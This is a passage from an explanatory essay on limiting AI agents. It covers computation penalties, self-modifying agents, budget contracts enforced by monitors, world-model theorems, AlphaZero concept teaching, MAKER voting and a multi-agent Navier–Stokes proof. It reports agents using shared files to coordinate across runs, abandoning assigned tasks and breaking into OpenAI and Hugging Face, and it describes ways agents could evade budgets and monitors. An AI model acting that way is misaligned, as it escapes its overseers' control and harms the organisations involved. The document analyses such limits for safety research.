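An agent may also have reasons not to build an unlimited successor. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that in most situations agents have an incentive to build only subagents they can control, because a subagent they can stop and redirect is more useful. A limited agent that trains a stronger one also has to give it the right goal, which is the problem its designers faced. The agent can avoid that problem by copying itself, but the copies inherit any limits in its weights.

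These incentives protect the agent's goal more than its designers' limits. In one of the paper's examples, agents avoid building some kinds of unstoppable subagent, but they have no reason to put a stop function in a subagent that makes petrol engines, because the penalty in their reward applies only to fully assembled cars.

### Charging the agent for computation

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving the agent a reason to limit itself by taking away a little utility whenever a bit changed anywhere in the system. The penalty would be very small at first and rise steeply as the agent computed more. Unlike the deduction in the value of computation, which reflects a real shortage of time or hardware, this penalty would apply even if computing power were plentiful.

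Suppose an agent gains 1 point each time it doubles its computation, and loses (n/1,000)³ points for using n units. The penalty is 0.001 points for 100 units, 1 point for 1,000 and 1,000 points for 10,000, so the agent does best by stopping at about 780 units. If each doubling earned a million points instead, the agent would stop at about 78,000 units, only 100 times as many. If the penalty rose in proportion to n, the same increase in value would make the agent use a million times as many units.

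A penalty that rises steeply with computation also rewards an agent for splitting up its work. One system that uses 10,000 units of computation loses 1,000 points, but 100 copies that use 100 units each lose only 0.1 points in total if the penalty applies to each copy separately. Applying the penalty to the copies' combined computation removes this advantage but still leaves out computation on other people's machines. If the penalty covered all computation everywhere, the agent would have a reason to switch off other people's computers.

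The penalty also has to become part of the agent's own goals. A model trained with this penalty might learn only to write short answers, and then use tools heavily. An agent that tries to think less may also skip the checks that would have revealed a plan's side effects. Kulveit proposed the penalty as one safeguard among many, and it is more plausible as a supplement to other limits than as a replacement.

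### Imperfect agents that can modify themselves

Small errors can also gradually degrade an agent's good behaviour, even if it never tries to escape. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyses an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step. The agent earns between 0 and 1 points per step and values a point at the next step γ times as much as a point now. Its expected discounted total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) points, or 100 if γ is 0.99.

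Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by having this freedom if it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goal. Tětek and colleagues relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality in four ways. The table shows their limits on the agent's loss when γ is 0.99.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss, out of 100 points | Does it grow over time? |
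|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall up to 0.01 points short of the best | 0.01 at first | Yes, exponentially |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | No |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 | 99.5 | No |
| It values the future too little | Depends on how impatient it is | No |

In the first case, with an error of ε, the expected loss at step t can be as high as

ε/γ^(t−1)

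until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With these numbers it is about 1.5 points at step 500 and all 100 points by about step 920. Discounting is the reason. At the first step, the agent values a loss of 100 points at step 920 at only about 0.01 points. An agent that makes errors of that size may therefore adopt a policy that will eventually become useless. A more impatient agent can deteriorate faster. With γ at 0.9, it can lose everything by about step 67.

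The other three agents optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. They reject any change that looks worse to them, so self-modification does not increase their errors. But their mistaken probabilities can still cause very large losses at the first step. The limit of 99.5 may be up to twice the true worst case, but even half of it would be a large loss.

The result raises a concern about soft optimisation, which deliberately produces agents that don't always take the best action. It doesn't show that quantilisers deteriorate in this way, and Tětek and colleagues suggest studying Ortega and colleagues' model next. They consider only the worst case, in which the agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody can correct it. Current agents rarely have that much freedom. But an agent that rewrites its own instructions or notebook is choosing part of its policy for the next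 run, so designers have a reason to restrict such changes or have people review them.

### Budgets enforced from outside

A limit is harder for an agent to remove if something outside the agent enforces it. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a system that enforces limits this way. They describe a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 without a budget or a stopping rule. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of asking for clarification, which ran for eleven days and contributed to a $47,000 bill.

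A contract gives an agent a list of permitted tools, a budget for each resource, a time limit and a test of success. A monitor adds up what the agent has used after each action and stops it if any total exceeds its budget. The agent's cooperation isn't necessary, which matters because language models often exceed tight budgets that they know about only from a prompt. When an agent delegates work, the subagents' budgets b₁ to bₙ have to fit within its own budget B:

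b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

A million copies would therefore have to share one budget, so splitting up the work gains them nothing.

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without it, the agents had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems. The drop could be due to chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss. Average use under the contract was far below the cap, so most of the saving probably came from having fewer rounds and from telling the agents how much budget they had left.

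In another experiment, three agents worked together on each of 50 research topics, and their separate budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so a single long call can exceed the budget. Developers can reduce such overruns by capping the length of each reply.

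Tight limits can also make agents less successful. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with medium reasoning effort and 90 seconds per puzzle solved 86%. With no extended reasoning and 30 seconds, it solved 70%, and about a quarter of its attempts ran out of time.

Contracts can reliably limit the number of calls and rounds, and can limit elapsed time by checking it before each action. The list of tools limits what an agent can reach. But a contract does not limit which concepts an agent uses or how hard it optimises within its budget. An agent with 50,000 tokens can write a program that searches a billion options. The monitor can measure that program's running time on a machine it covers, but not on a rented server, so the permitted tools must not let the agent rent one. Ye and Tan's experiments involved agents that wasted resources by accident, and did not test whether an agent could get around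 the monitor. The budget also stops applying once the agent hands over its plan, which a person can then carry out with as much computing power as they can afford.

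## Can bounded systems match or exceed human ability?

People and AI systems are all bounded agents, so the chess programs that have outplayed the best human players since the 1990s show that bounded systems can exceed human ability at some tasks. For safety, the question is whether a system can match or exceed people under a limit tight enough to prevent serious harm when its goal is wrong. Some narrow systems do, such as AlphaFold. No system has clearly been shown to do so for broad work such as scientific research, and the evidence varies with the type of limit. Chess programs built on human concepts were already superhuman. Tightly limited components have together completed a very long task without a mistake, but the most impressive results used enormous total computation. There is least evidence about limits on optimisation.

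### How much does a capable agent have to know?

A concept limit leaves a system ignorant of part of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without knowing how its environment works.

The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in twelve steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The first option has a depth of 12 and the second a depth of 1, so the goal has a depth of 12.

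Richens and colleagues define a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. This definition limits how badly the agent can perform, but not the time, memory or concepts it can use.

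A world model here is a list of the probabilities that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues recover this list from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pressing a certain button opens a door 70% of the time, and that the agent has to choose between two goals:

- Press the button ten times, with the door opening at most r times.
- Press the button ten times, with the door opening more than r times.

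The two goals begin with different actions, so the agent's first move reveals which one it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, which is the second when r is 6 (a 65% chance) and the first when r is 7 (a 62% chance). It would switch between those two values of r only if the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 1,000 presses instead of ten, that range would be only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. The method needs only the agent's first move for each value of r, so nobody has to carry out the presses.

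An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices give a less precise estimate. If the true probability is P and the estimate is P̂, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within about 0.11. At depth 5,001 the error is at most about 0.01. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reveals the probability to within about 0.03 at that depth. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails.

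The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in 1,000 times, the first agent's estimate can be off by nearly seven times the true probability. Such an agent could be highly capable without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for agents that pursue only immediate goals, where the next state has to be the right one. Even if such an agent is perfect, we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that action may be the same whether it works 51% of the time or 99%.

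An agent limited to immediate goals can therefore be excellent at each step without a model of how its world works. This is attractive for safety, but something else must choose the steps. If a controller combines them into long tasks, the theorem applies to the agent and controller as one system, which must contain the world model that the agent lacks.

The theorem also implies that knowledge is hard to withhold from a general system. For example, Arbital's behaviourist genie would avoid modelling human minds in detail. But if it could reliably pursue many different long goals that depended on how people react, its choices would have to encode accurate predictions of those reactions, so its designer could not keep it ignorant of people. A system that does one job may need far less knowledge, because it can follow a routine that works for that job.

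The proof does not cover environments the agent can only partly observe, which include nearly all real ones. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but the agent may not use it to plan. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the definition. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from these agents, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They suggest using such models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, since the models become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

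### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A system could model its world accurately and still use only concepts that people understand. Chess offers some evidence that such a system could exceed human ability. Early chess programs judged positions using human knowledge and beat people by examining far more lines of play. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network.

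In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They compared the lines of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. A candidate concept was a pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred line than along the rejected one.

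They then applied two filters. One filter kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in such positions, improved on new positions after training on examples of the concept. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, many of which may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position. The other filter kept concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, and removed 27% of the remaining candidates.

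Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
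|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square. Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, but combining the two in this way was new. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and solved two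 of the next four.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and all of them saw AlphaZero's answers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general, though top players look for unusual ideas anyway. The players may also have learned more than their scores show. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but then chose another.

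The results suggest that people can learn at least some of the ideas behind superhuman play, so a system limited to concepts people can learn could still exceed human ability. But AlphaZero was free to use other concepts, so the study doesn't show how well it would play with only the learnable ones. The best chess programs before AlphaZero are better evidence, because their designers built them from human knowledge. They were weaker than AlphaZero but stronger than any person.

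Someone who has learned a concept may still be unable to supervise a system that uses it. After studying the answers, some of the world's best players still disagreed with AlphaZero on about half the puzzles. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly in words. Even if every idea in a plan is familiar, a person may not have time to check how the ideas work together. The proposed chain of increasingly complex models is meant to help with this, but nobody has built one.

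### A million steps by a small model

If one system has too little computation for a task, several may be able to divide it up. *Factored cognition* is the idea of splitting a hard problem into pieces so small that someone with little time and no view of the whole can do each one. The research organisation Ought tested this idea with people in the late 2010s. In one set of experiments, programmers took turns working on a problem for about ten minutes each, relying on notes from those before them. The experiments didn't settle how many hard problems people can split up this way.

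Language models have made such experiments much easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks.

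MAKER uses a separate call to a model for each move. The call receives a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same mistake, the correct answer wins the vote with probability

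1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right would typically make a mistake within about 100 moves. If an answer must lead by k = 3 votes to be accepted, the model would have about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With k = 4, the chance would be about 99%, and each move would take only about four calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

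The voting works because each piece is small. If a model had to produce 1,000 moves in one call, two calls would rarely give the same sequence. At 99% accuracy per move, reaching reliable agreement would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on small pieces.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no extended reasoning, and set k to 3. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had gone wrong. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, and discarding these answers made such mistakes less likely. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no errors.

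Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The steps are known in advance, and the prompt supplies the strategy. Each call needs only the current position and the previous move. The strategy allows exactly one correct move at each step, so votes are easy to compare. In research or engineering, much of the difficulty is finding the right steps, and a late discovery can change the whole plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good way to split a task automatically.

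A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as they acknowledge. Their experiment is evidence that limited components can follow a plan for longer and more accurately than a person could, but people supplied the plan. This arrangement could be good for safety, since each call has little room to pursue a plan of its own. But a model that sees only one step may not recognise that it is helping with something harmful.

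### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a much larger group of agents solved a problem for which nobody had a plan. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the proof also passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

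According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They ran on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean check took another 17 hours. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute.

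OpenAI's staff gave the agents important guidance. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, which persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and give them that solution. The staff later used an AI coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

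The result shows that a group of bounded agents can do what human experts had failed to do. It provides little evidence about what agents can do under tight limits, because OpenAI gave these agents its best model and a great deal of computing power. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

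Using many agents can also be wasteful. Sunehag points out that a collective may outperform each of its members and still need more total work than one system with their combined resources. He would say the collective has a lower grasp of the task, meaning it achieves less with a given amount of work. Some of the extra work goes into setting up and maintaining the organisation, which can be difficult even when the task is simple.

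Suppose one system could solve a problem with 100 hours of computing. Ten agents might each need ten hours to do their share, plus five hours to read messages and repeat each other's work. The group would finish in 15 hours but use 150 hours of computing. A cap of 120 hours on total computing would allow the single system and stop the group, while a cap of 20 hours on elapsed time would do the reverse. A designer who wants to limit what a group can achieve should therefore cap its total computation. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a single system, so nobody can say how much of the Navier–Stokes work went into coordination.

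Sunehag suggests that groups could work more efficiently if one agent, directed by a person, kept the records and assigned the work, because this avoids the effort of finding partners and negotiating roles. This may also be safer. He describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents used shared files as message boards across hundreds of separate runs. Some agents left their assigned tasks to join collective projects, and the unauthorised cooperation led to break-ins at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The shared files had removed the useful limit of keeping each run separate.

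Superhuman results also don't automatically improve human understanding. Days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that the main value of solving such problems is the insight mathematicians gain along the way. By Sunehag's account, a proof improves human grasp if it gives people ideas that reduce their work on related problems. Early signs of this appeared for Navier–Stokes. One paper, posted the next day, used a language model to study the Lean proof and derive a further result. Another explained part of the construction more simply.

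### Small networks that run many times

A small system can also do well by reusing the same network. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a draft answer and improves it by running the same two layers repeatedly. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and about 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several much larger language models did worse at the time. A version of the network also solved about 87% of a set of very difficult sudokus.

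Each of these networks learns one kind of puzzle from many examples and can't read a question or move on to an unrelated task. They show that some kinds of reasoning need very little stored knowledge, but a system that answers questions about medicine has to store medical facts somewhere.

The network can also do a lot of computation on each puzzle despite its small size. Every repetition adds to its opaque serial depth, so a small network that runs many times can be deeper than a large one that runs once. A developer who caps only the number of parameters may therefore end up with a system whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

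A system can also do the opposite and use more stored knowledge to save computation. Sunehag mentions a transformer that plays chess well without searching through possible moves. It learned from the values that a conventional chess program had assigned to moves by searching, so a cap on computation during play would hardly affect it.

A system with a cap on either its size or its running time can still be highly capable, because it can use more of the resources that aren't capped. Capping both would be more restrictive. Sparse networks and filtered training data also restrict what a model contains, but the tests of these methods used models far below expert level.

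### Exceeding people without optimising hard

A system with limited optimisation may still be more reliable than the people it learned from. Suppose a quantiliser has an accurate score and a base distribution that perfectly imitates an expert. If one in 20 of the expert's attempts produces a good design, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will produce one every time, because it samples from the top 1% of the expert's designs and the top 5% are all good. However, it will seldom produce a design that the expert would almost never think of.

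MAKER's voting is an even milder way to improve on a base model. It favours the answer the model already gives most often, whereas a quantiliser favours high-scoring answers, which may be rare. If a model gives a particular wrong answer once in 1,000 calls and is otherwise right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing that answer to about one in a billion. Voting has no score to exploit, so the Goodhart effect is unlikely to arise. But it can't find an unusual good idea, and if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes the mistake nearly certain.

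The Navier–Stokes agents needed the opposite approach, a very long search for a rare success. Hard optimisation was less dangerous there because the task had a dependable test, which few other tasks have. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so people mainly had to check that the formal statement described the right problem.

Where there is no such test, soft optimisation is safer, but the system can be only moderately better than its base. A stronger base would help, and today's best language models already exceed experts at some kinds of work. But one reason to trust a base that imitates people is that people have a long record of acting in similar situations without causing a catastrophe. A superhuman base would often propose plans that no person has tried, so that record would give much less assurance that they are safe.
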